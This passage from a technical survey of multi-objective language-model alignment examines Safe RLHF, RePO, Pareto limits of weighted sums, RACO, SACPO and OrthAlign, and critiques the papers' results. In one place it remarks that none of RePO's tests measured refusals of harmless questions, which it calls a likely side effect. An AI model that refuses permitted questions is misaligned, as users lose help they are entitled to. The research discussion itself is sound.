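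A limit on sycophancy would have counteracted the change, because the penalty would have grown as long as the model exceeded the limit. But enforcing a limit requires measuring sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and only some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

### Maximising helpfulness under a limit

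Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought limits of this kind to RLHF. Their raters compare each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each reply as safe or unsafe. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels.

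The labels give the cost scale a meaningful zero. The cost model is trained with $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that a reply is harmful, so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance, 3 means about 95% and −3 means about 5%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

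They keep the usual KL penalty as well. To solve the problem, they turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

With a fixed $\lambda$ this would be ordinary scalarisation. Safe RLHF instead alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier:

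$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If a model stays well within the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and training focuses on helpfulness. Unlike projection, an upper limit therefore does not force such a model up to the target.

One update looks like this, using the settings from the first round of training ($\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $\tau = 0$) and invented scores:

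1. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts, and their average cost is 6.
2. One reply scores 2.00 above expectation on reward and 1.95 above expectation on cost. Its combined score is $(2.00 - 1 \times 1.95)/(1 + 1) = +0.025$, so training makes it slightly more likely. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ keeps the size of the updates steady.
3. The average cost is 6 above the limit, so $\ln \lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.06 and $\lambda$ becomes 1.062.
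4. In the next batch, a reply with the same two scores gets $(2.00 - 1.062 \times 1.95)/2.062 = -0.034$, so training makes it less likely.

If the average cost later fell to −4, the multiplier would drop to 1.018 and training would marginally favor the reply again.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Human raters labelled 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

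The multiplier may not account for all of these gains, because each round also used new preference data, and later rounds added prompts researchers wrote to attack the model. A more direct test compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one attribute but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better in GPT-4's evaluations.

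In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same best policy. The difference must therefore come from the path training took, from noise, or from a better weight that the researchers didn't try. Even if the last explanation is right, a multiplier is still more practical because it replaces a search over weights with a single run. But a multiplier doesn't require joint training, since Wachi and colleagues aim for the same kind of average limit in steps.

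### Safe replies that offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe replies offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. The table shows three invented models answering the same ten prompts. The last column averages the costs after setting negative ones to zero.

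| Model | Cost on seven prompts | Cost on three prompts | Harmful replies | Average cost | Average positive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −6 each | +8 each | 3 | −1.8 | 2.4 |
| Firmer refusals | −8 each | +8 each | 3 | −3.2 | 2.4 |
| No harmful replies | −1 each | −1 each | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

All three models meet a limit of zero on the average. With a limit of −3, which Dai and colleagues used in their second and third rounds, only the model with firmer refusals passes. That model still gives three harmful replies, while the model that gives none has the worst average.

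Real models can also meet an average limit while some of their replies are unsafe. Peng and colleagues tested the published model from the first round of Safe RLHF, which had a limit of zero. Its average cost was −12.50, yet 9.4% of its replies had a cost above zero. In a more direct experiment, they used prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the average limit still left about a third of the replies in each batch unsafe.

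Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), penalises only positive costs:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big]$$

A safe reply can no longer cancel a harmful one, because the lowest value it can contribute is zero. RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe replies. It updates the model on safe replies using the reward alone, and on unsafe replies using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. It then adds the average positive cost, times a learning rate, to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ never falls. For the original model in the table, starting from $\lambda = 1$, Safe RLHF would lower $\lambda$ to 0.982, while RePO with its published learning rate of 0.1 would raise it to 1.24.

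In the experiment on prompts where the average limit had no effect, only a few replies per batch of 128 remained unsafe after RePO. The table below gives results on broader tests. The scores in the reward, cost and first safety columns come from the models that guided training, so GPT-4o's judgments are more independent.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe replies (cost model) | Safe replies (GPT-4o) |
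|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was safer and kept more of the reward in both cases. Peng and colleagues attribute its advantage over Safe RLHF to ignoring negative costs, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their model with one Dai's group had trained and published. For Llama, they trained both models themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. None of the tests measured how often the models refuse harmless questions, although such refusals are the most likely side effect of a penalty that only rises.

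RePO also aims to make every reply safe but does not achieve this. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a strict limit on every reply, but the proof lets $\lambda$ grow without bound, while they cap it at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. Even without the cap, a language model could not meet such a limit exactly, because it gives every text a nonzero probability. On prompts about physical safety, GPT-4o judged only 49% of RePO's replies safe, though that was more than twice the share for Safe RLHF.

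Averages can hide weak categories, just as they hide individual replies. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, tested the three Safe RLHF models on 4,488 harmful prompts. The models from the first and third rounds were safer overall than Alpaca-7B but remained weak in particular categories, such as adult content. The second-round model was adequately safe in every category but less helpful than Alpaca-7B. A developer could set a separate limit for each category, but each added limit would need another cost estimate and another multiplier.

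Later methods change either the limit or the way of enforcing it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires high statistical confidence that a model is safe and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the multiplier and trains models that also process images.

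### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A common argument against weights is that they miss parts of the Pareto frontier. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), an engineering paper, states that the best solution for a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal. It also states that every Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some choice of weights if the set of attainable scores, together with all scores worse than those, is convex. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that a weighted sum can reach only the two ends of a frontier that curves inwards.

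Suppose the careful answer to the earlier question about medicines now scores only 0.45 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the full answer still scores 1 and 0, and the refusal 0 and 1. If the model must always give the same reply, the careful answer is Pareto-optimal, but no weights give it the highest score. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1 - w$ on harmlessness, it always scores 0.45. The full answer scores $w$ and the refusal $1 - w$, and one of these is always at least 0.5. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such a point unsupported.

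Weighted sums can again reach the whole frontier if the model is allowed to choose replies at random. An even mix of full answers and refusals averages 0.5 on both objectives, so the careful answer is no longer Pareto-optimal. But this relies on the same averaging as safety compensation, and half the users would receive dangerous detail.

Replacing the weight with an average limit does not solve this problem. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.4, the most helpful policy gives the dangerous answer 60% of the time and refuses otherwise. If every reply must score at least 0.4, the best choice is the careful answer. A weighted sum can also select the careful answer if it penalizes each reply only for its shortfall below 0.4, at a rate above 1.375 per point. In this example, whether the developer applies the requirement to the average or to each reply matters more than whether they use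 a weight or a limit.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With equal weights and no randomising, this method selects the careful answer because it falls short by 0.55 on each objective, while each of the other answers falls short by 1 on one objective.

Convexity also applies only to the set of distributions, not to the network's weights. Averaging two networks' weights generally does not average their output distributions, and training can stop at a point that no small adjustment improves. So even when the right weights exist, gradient descent may not find the policy they define.

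### Correcting opposing gradients

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, try to improve the individual training steps. Their method, RACO, needs no reward or cost model. It computes a separate DPO loss for each objective from that objective's preference pairs, then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each loss, which points in the direction of fastest increase.

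Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, since a small step that follows one of them downhill then raises the other loss. Ordinary weighted training follows the combined gradient $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. This can increase the loss with the smaller weight even when some other direction would reduce both. RACO adjusts the step as follows:

1. Compute each $g_i$ and the weighted gradient $g_0$.
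2. Among all directions within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, look for the one that does most for whichever objective improves least. The solution gives a correction $p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2$, where the coefficients $p_i$ sum to one.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that is larger than the developer's weight $w_i$ to that weight.
4. Scale the correction to length $c\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and step downhill along the result.

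RACO runs this calculation at every training step and has no separate test for conflict. Steps 1, 2 and 4 come from an older method called CAGrad. Chen and colleagues added the cap in step 3 because CAGrad's correction can give too much influence to an objective the developer considers minor.

In the worked example, two fully opposed objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Their gradients are $g_1 = (1, -1.76)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 0.24)$, with a dot product of about −1.42. CAGrad gives them coefficients of 0.69 and 0.31, so the objective with 5% of the weight dominates the correction. The cap lowers that objective's coefficient from 0.69 to 0.05, the same as its weight.

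| Method | Steps | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad | 1 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO | 1 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum | 100 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 100 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 100 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, only CAGrad has improved both objectives. RACO has harmed the minor objective more than the plain weighted sum has, partly because its correction points in almost the same direction as $g_0$, which lengthens the step. After 100 steps, RACO is between the other two methods on every loss. In this example, RACO compromises between protecting the minor objective and following the developer's weights.

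The main theorem shows that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. No small change from such a point would improve every objective to first order. But ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum has the same guarantee, and the theorem's bound on convergence speed is best when $c = 0$, which turns the correction off. RACO can therefore do better only by reaching a different critical point or by being at a better point when training stops. Chen and colleagues also note that the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas in practice they are estimated from small random batches, and that it does not establish global Pareto optimality.

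The experiments are more favorable than the theory. The data were 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the objectives were quality and brevity. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a weighted sum of DPO losses, with 80% of the weight on quality, improved its preference for better summaries but not for shorter ones. RACO improved both. It also had the best frontier across five settings of the weights, for both Llama and Qwen3-4B. When the objectives disagree on a pair, any gain on one is an equal loss on the other under the researchers' measure, so a gain on both has to come from the pairs where the objectives agree.

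Results on helpfulness and harmlessness were less consistent. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's replies against those of two baselines, the weighted sum and AMoPO, which adapts its weights during training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RACO won between 51% and 79% of comparisons, depending on the weights and the baseline. For Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it won less than half of comparisons in four of six settings. The percentages are consistent with a test of 166 comparisons, which would make the sampling error about 4 points, so several results are close to a tie. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, while RACO sometimes gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

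Correcting gradients also takes more computation, because it requires a separate backward pass for each objective. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It uses a covariance signal for each objective to adjust the reward weights during training, and it needs no separate gradients.

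## The case for correcting attributes in steps

Safe RLHF and RACO keep every objective active throughout training, which makes them complicated to run. Wachi and colleagues argue that developers can avoid this with SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation), which uses an ordinary single-objective method such as DPO for each attribute in turn. They base SACPO on their proof that, under ideal conditions, it produces the same result as joint training.

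### Two stages, one optimum

Let $r$ score a reply's helpfulness and $g$ its safety, with higher values better for both. The goal is the most helpful model whose average safety is at least $b$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] \ge b$$

As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier $\lambda$ turns the limit into part of the objective, so the model maximises $r + \lambda g$ minus the KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy then gives, apart from normalisation,

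$$\pi^{*} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp\Big(\frac{r + \lambda g}{\beta}\Big) = \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)\Big] \exp\Big(\frac{\lambda g}{\beta}\Big)$$

The part in square brackets is the model that training on helpfulness alone would produce. Call it $\pi_r$. Now train $\pi_r$ on safety alone, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ as the price of moving away from it:

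$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[g(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The same formula gives $\pi_r \exp(\lambda g/\beta)$, which is the joint solution. Since the order of the factors doesn't matter, a developer could also align for safety first, with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$, and then for helpfulness, with a coefficient of $\beta$. Wachi and colleagues extend the proof to any number of safety scores, with one stage for each.

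The safety stage needs no data on helpfulness. If two replies are equally safe, the final model keeps the ratio of their probabilities under $\pi_r$, so it retains what it learned about helpfulness. With DPO, the developer only has to replace $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\pi_r$ and $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$ in the loss. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 4$, the second stage uses 0.025.

### What the proof assumes

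The proof depends on the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which Wachi and colleagues call reverse KL. Under this penalty, each stage multiplies probabilities by an exponential of its score, so applying two stages adds their scores in the exponent. Under a chi-squared penalty, each stage would instead multiply probabilities by a factor like $1 + r/\beta$. The product of two such factors contains an extra term in $r \cdot g$, so two stages would no longer give the same result as one joint stage.

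The reference model also has to change between stages. If the safety stage kept $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as its reference, its optimum would be $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(\lambda g/\beta)$ regardless of the starting model. Any helpfulness gained in the first stage would then survive only if training stopped before reaching that optimum.

Exact optimisation is the hardest condition to meet. When training falls short of it, the second stage can change things that should stay fixed under the formula. However, Bhandari and colleagues found that later DPO stages do not uniformly damage earlier objectives. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that its theory does not imply that sequential training will match training on the pooled data, because the two procedures differ when training is finite.

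Training on pooled preference data can have a different optimum from the theorem's joint solution. Suppose that reply A leads reply B by 2 points on helpfulness and 2 on safety. With $\lambda = 1$, the joint solution gives A a lead of 4 points. In a pooled dataset, 88% of the comparisons on each attribute favor A, so one DPO run on all of them learns a lead of only 2 points. The theorem therefore shows that steps can match joint training on the summed scores, but not that they match training on the mixed preference pairs.

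Finally, $g$ must be a fixed score for each prompt and reply. Wachi and colleagues suggest that their framework could also preserve the diversity of a model's output, using a score computed from the model's own probabilities, but the proof does not cover that score because it would change during training. The requirement does allow the developer to limit the gap in regard between two groups. If $g$ is the regard in replies about one group and minus the regard in replies about the other, its average measures the gap, and the developer can set upper and lower limits on it.

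### Finding the right strength

The theorem takes $\lambda$ as given. Wachi and colleagues guarantee that a suitable value exists by assuming that some model meets the safety limit by a margin. This assumption is usually easy to satisfy, because a model can refuse everything. Finding the value is harder, because each correction affects how strong the other must be, as with toxicity and gender earlier.

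Take the question about medicines with its original scores, where the careful answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. Suppose that the reference model gives equal probability to the full answer, the careful answer and the refusal, that $\beta = 0.2$, and that average harmlessness must be at least 0.7.

| Procedure | $\lambda$ | Harmlessness after stage 1 | Final harmlessness | Final helpfulness |
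|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first, then safety tuned to the limit | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Safety first, tuned to the limit at that stage | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Safety first, with the joint solution's $\lambda$ | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tuning safety last gives the joint solution because the helpfulness stage is already in place when the developer chooses $\lambda$. Tuning safety first gives a $\lambda$ about seven times too low. The model meets the limit after the first stage but loses most of its harmlessness in the second. To succeed in that order, the developer would have to overshoot to 0.93 before knowing how much harmlessness the second stage would remove.

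A developer with two limits, such as one on toxicity and one on privacy leaks, has to apply one before the other, and so may need repeated passes, as with the projections described earlier.

Errors in $\lambda$ may be expensive. Wachi and colleagues prove upper bounds on the loss of reward and on the violation of the safety limit, and both bounds grow exponentially with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\Big(\text{error in the estimated scores} + |\lambda^{*} - \hat\lambda|\,B\Big)$$

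where $\lambda^{*}$ is the right multiplier, $\hat\lambda$ is the one used, and $B$ limits the size of the scores. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, an error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ contributes a factor of 7.4, and an error of 0.5 contributes about 22,000. These are worst cases, and they are no argument for joint training, since they describe the best policy for the estimated scores however the developer reaches it. They also leave out the failure of either stage to reach its optimum, which is where steps and joint training could differ.

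### The experiment on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the same model used for Safe RLHF. Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of more than 30,000 pairs of replies that experts had ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each stage took about an hour on eight GPUs.

GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the original model. It judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful replies. The Safe RLHF study had used red-teaming prompts for both, but Wachi and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-4 rated safe models' replies to such prompts as more helpful than human readers did.

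The table shows win rates against the original model. "Strength" is the second-stage penalty, $\beta/\lambda$, and a lower value means a stronger correction. The first-stage penalty was 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety.

| Training | Strength | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | – | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO for safety only | – | 60.5% | 81.1% |
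| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.025 | 63.8% | 76.1% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.05 | 67.2% | 73.8% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 67.2% | 80.7% |

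At a strength of 0.025, applying SACPO for helpfulness and then for safety beat Safe RLHF by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness. This is good evidence that SACPO works, but it only weakly supports training in steps over joint training, because Safe RLHF uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, while SACPO uses DPO. DPO for safety alone matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and beat it by 12 points on harmlessness. Much of SACPO's advantage could therefore come from DPO, and the experiment had no joint version of DPO to test this.

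Wachi and colleagues conclude that the order of training made little difference in most cases. A noticeable exception came when they trained for safety and then for helpfulness at 0.01, which left the model less helpful than the original even though helpfulness was trained last. They suggest that the network could not represent the target or that DPO failed to optimise it, but they do not settle on either explanation.

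But most of these rows do not test the theorem, because they have different targets. The failed run applies both scores at a penalty of 0.01, which makes its pull towards helpfulness ten times as strong as in any run that started with helpfulness. Only one pair has the same target in both orders, with a penalty of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. Helpfulness first gave 62.7% and 79.3%, and safety first gave 67.2% and 80.7%. With so few prompts, each of these win rates has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the results fit the theorem but could also hide a moderate effect of order. (The standard deviations in the paper are mostly around 1 point or less, but they reflect repeated grading by GPT-4 and not the choice of prompts.)

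Two smaller experiments used other models, Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In both, DPO for helpfulness greatly reduced harmlessness, and the safety stage then raised it above the original level. During the safety stage, helpfulness fell slightly in Llama 2 and rose slightly in Pythia. Neither experiment included a joint method.

### Different data and methods for each stage

Correcting attributes in steps has practical advantages even if it doesn't beat joint training. Joint versions of DPO need replies to the same prompts with information about every attribute, and they use the same algorithm throughout. Wachi and colleagues cite two examples, MODPO (multi-objective DPO), which also needs separate reward models, and C-DPO (constrained DPO), which has to repeat DPO while it adjusts the multiplier. In SACPO, which works in steps, the safety data can come from different prompts and annotators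 and use a different kind of feedback.

A developer can also test the model between stages and repeat only the stage that went wrong. Someone else may already have done the first stage, since under the theorem a developer can take a published chat model as $\pi_r$ and add one attribute to it. This saves a lot of work when the original preference data are private.

Using a different algorithm for each stage gave uneven results. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single replies labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety did as well as any two-stage run, with 72.5% on helpfulness and 78.9% on harmlessness at a strength of 0.025. DPO followed by KTO failed, as harmlessness stayed between 45% and 53% at all four strengths, close to the 49% before the safety stage. Helpfulness also fell from 79% to between 48% and 66%.

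Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training and leave the reason open. The theorem does not strictly cover KTO in any case. Suppose that raters call a reply desirable with probability $q$, and that the two labels have equal weight. The expected KTO loss is then proportional to

$$q + (1 - 2q)\,\sigma(z)$$

where $z$ increases as the model makes the reply likelier. Whenever $q$ is above one half, the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, whether 51% or 99% of raters approve. KTO's optimum therefore does not reproduce the graded score $g$ that the proof requires. This cannot be the whole explanation for the failure, because KTO worked well in the first stage.

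### Averaging two stages to avoid a search

Each new value of $\lambda$ requires another safety stage, and updating $\lambda$ during training would require repeated evaluations, which are slow and noisy for language models. Wachi and colleagues propose a shortcut called P-SACPO. They run the safety stage once, deliberately too strongly, and then average the weights of the models from before and after it. By changing $q$, the safer model's share of the average, they can try several balances without retraining.

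There is a reason to expect this to work. The weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions is

$$\pi_r^{\,1-q}\,\Big[\pi_r \exp\Big(\frac{\bar\lambda g}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^{q} = \pi_r \exp\Big(\frac{q\bar\lambda g}{\beta}\Big)$$

apart from normalisation, where $\bar\lambda$ is the excessive multiplier. This is exactly the SACPO solution for the smaller multiplier $q\bar\lambda$. But P-SACPO averages weights, not log-probabilities, and the results do not follow the formula closely. With $\bar\lambda = 10$, an even average should resemble a safety stage with $\lambda = 5$. It scored 78.7% on helpfulness and 65.1% on harmlessness, whereas an actual safety stage with $\lambda = 4$ had scored 68.5% and 80.5%. Averaging weakened the safety correction much more than halving $\lambda$ should.

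With three quarters of the weight on the safer model, P-SACPO scored 76.4% on helpfulness and 76.8% on harmlessness. On both attributes, it beat the two-stage DPO run at 0.05 and the most balanced plain average of a helpfulness-only and a safety-only model (69.4% and 69.0%).

### Keeping later updates out of the way

SACPO relies on the penalty to preserve the first stage. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, restrict the weight changes themselves, so that the second stage can use only directions that the first stage left free. For safety followed by helpfulness, the method works like this:

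1. Train for safety with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix fixed and adds a small trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to it. Here $\Delta W$ has rank 16, so it can change a layer's output in only 16 independent directions.
2. Find these directions by singular value decomposition, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. For an input $x$, each term measures $x$ along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output.
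3. Decide how many unused directions to open. OrthAlign pretends that the second stage has already filled $k$ of them, by setting their $\sigma_i$ to the average of the 16 used ones. It then measures how much the model still favors the preferred replies in the safety data, and searches for the largest $k$ that keeps the loss within a tolerance.
4. Train for helpfulness, projecting every gradient onto the chosen directions. If the columns of $\hat U$ are those directions, the update is $\hat U \hat U^{\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}$.

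By default, the third step keeps at least two thirds of the original safety reward. In the published measurements, the reward falls from 3.72 with 16 directions to just above two thirds of that with 28, so the second stage gets 12. Opening more directions brought little benefit. In a test of different sizes, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while the helpfulness win rate stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% from 14 directions upwards.

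The two updates can still interfere, so Lin and colleagues overstate the case when they describe them as mathematically non-interfering. The projection limits the directions in which the second update can move a layer's output, but not which prompts the update affects. The second update still changes the layer's output for a dangerous request, though along different directions from the safety correction, and later layers can mix the two changes. The researchers recognise part of this problem, which is why they limit the number of directions.

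The paper's main theorem does not show that its algorithm preserves a safety score. The theorem assumes that the score's gradient lies in a protected set of directions. An update perpendicular to those directions then has no first-order effect on the score, and the theorem bounds the second-order effect. But higher scores are defined as safer, so the developer needs a bound on how far the score can fall, and the theorem only bounds how far it can rise. The argument works if the score is a loss instead. Even then, the theorem's protected directions come from the curvature of the safety score, while the algorithm's come from $\Delta W$, and the proof does not connect the two.

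The restriction also means that SACPO's theorem no longer guarantees that the order of the stages is irrelevant. The theorem assumes that each stage reaches its own optimum, and a second stage that can move in only 12 directions per matrix generally will not.

Lin and colleagues tested both orders on a version of Llama 3 that had not yet had preference training. They measured harmlessness as the share of replies to AdvBench's harmful requests that the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged safe. They measured helpfulness as the win rate against the starting model on ordinary prompts.

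| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Safety only, DPO | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness only, DPO | 38.46% | 77.23% |
| Safety, then helpfulness, plain DPO | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Safety, then helpfulness, OrthAlign | 88.07% | 71.12% |
| Helpfulness, then safety, plain DPO | 75.07% | 62.36% |
| Helpfulness, then safety, OrthAlign | 92.69% | 61.87% |

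*OrthAlign* reports the same scores for plain DPO in both orders, 75.07% and 62.36%, but different averages, and the average for safety first (64.41) does not fit those scores. The table corrects that row with figures from *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, which shares an author with *OrthAlign*. These figures do fit the average. Elsewhere, *OrthAlign* gives 66.53% harmless replies for what seems to be the same run, so this baseline is uncertain by 10 points.

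OrthAlign worked as designed when safety was trained first. Training for helpfulness with plain DPO undid most of the safety training, or about half of it going by the higher figure. OrthAlign lost only 2 points of harmlessness and gained almost as much helpfulness as plain DPO did.

The results for the other order are harder to explain. OrthAlign should have protected helpfulness here, yet helpfulness fell from 77.23% to 61.87%, slightly further than with plain DPO. The gain was in safety, whose training OrthAlign had restricted. Perhaps confining an update to a few directions makes DPO more stable, whichever directions they are. Lin and colleagues varied the number of directions but did not test this by using the same number of randomly chosen directions.

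OrthAlign calls its method robust to training order because the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores is similar under both orders, at 79.59 and 77.27. But training safety last raised harmlessness by 4.6 points and lowered helpfulness by 9.3, so a developer who uses the method still has to decide which attribute to train last.

When truthfulness was added as a third stage after safety and helpfulness, OrthAlign's advantage over plain DPO was again almost entirely in safety. Plain DPO ended with 52.69% harmless replies and OrthAlign with 87.30%, while helpfulness and truthfulness each differed by less than a point. On a Mistral 7B model, harmlessness was 27.11% with plain DPO and 78.00% with OrthAlign. Safety was the most vulnerable to later training in these runs because two more stages followed it.

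## The case for training separately and combining later

P-SACPO lets a developer adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety after training by averaging two models. Supporters of separate training extend this idea to every attribute. They train one model, or one small set of changes, per attribute and choose how to weight them afterwards. They mainly argue that users want different balances and that a developer seldom knows the best one before seeing some replies. With joint training, each new balance requires another training run.

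Developers can combine the parts in the logits (the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities), the weights, or the activations (the internal values the model computes as it processes text).

### Combining logits

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine models at the logits. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), starts with several models $\pi_i$. Each comes from the same reference model, trained for its own reward $R_i$ with the same KL penalty. If training is perfect and the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the best policy for the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$ is the weighted geometric mean of these models, as shown earlier:

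$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

The developer therefore needs only the models' probabilities, and no reward model. MOD applies the same product to one token at a time and picks the token $s$ with the highest value:

$$y_t = \arg\max_s \prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

This is the same as adding the models' logits, multiplied by their weights, and taking the largest total.

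For whole replies, choosing the maximum is easy to justify. The reply with the highest product is also the reference model's likeliest reply among all those with at least the same weighted reward, since any likelier one would have a higher product. Choosing token by token is only an approximation. The exact probability of the next token under $\pi^{*}$ contains another factor:

$$\pi^{*}(s \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto C(s) \prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}, \qquad C(s) = \sum_z \prod_i \pi_i(z \mid x, y_{<t}, s)^{w_i}$$

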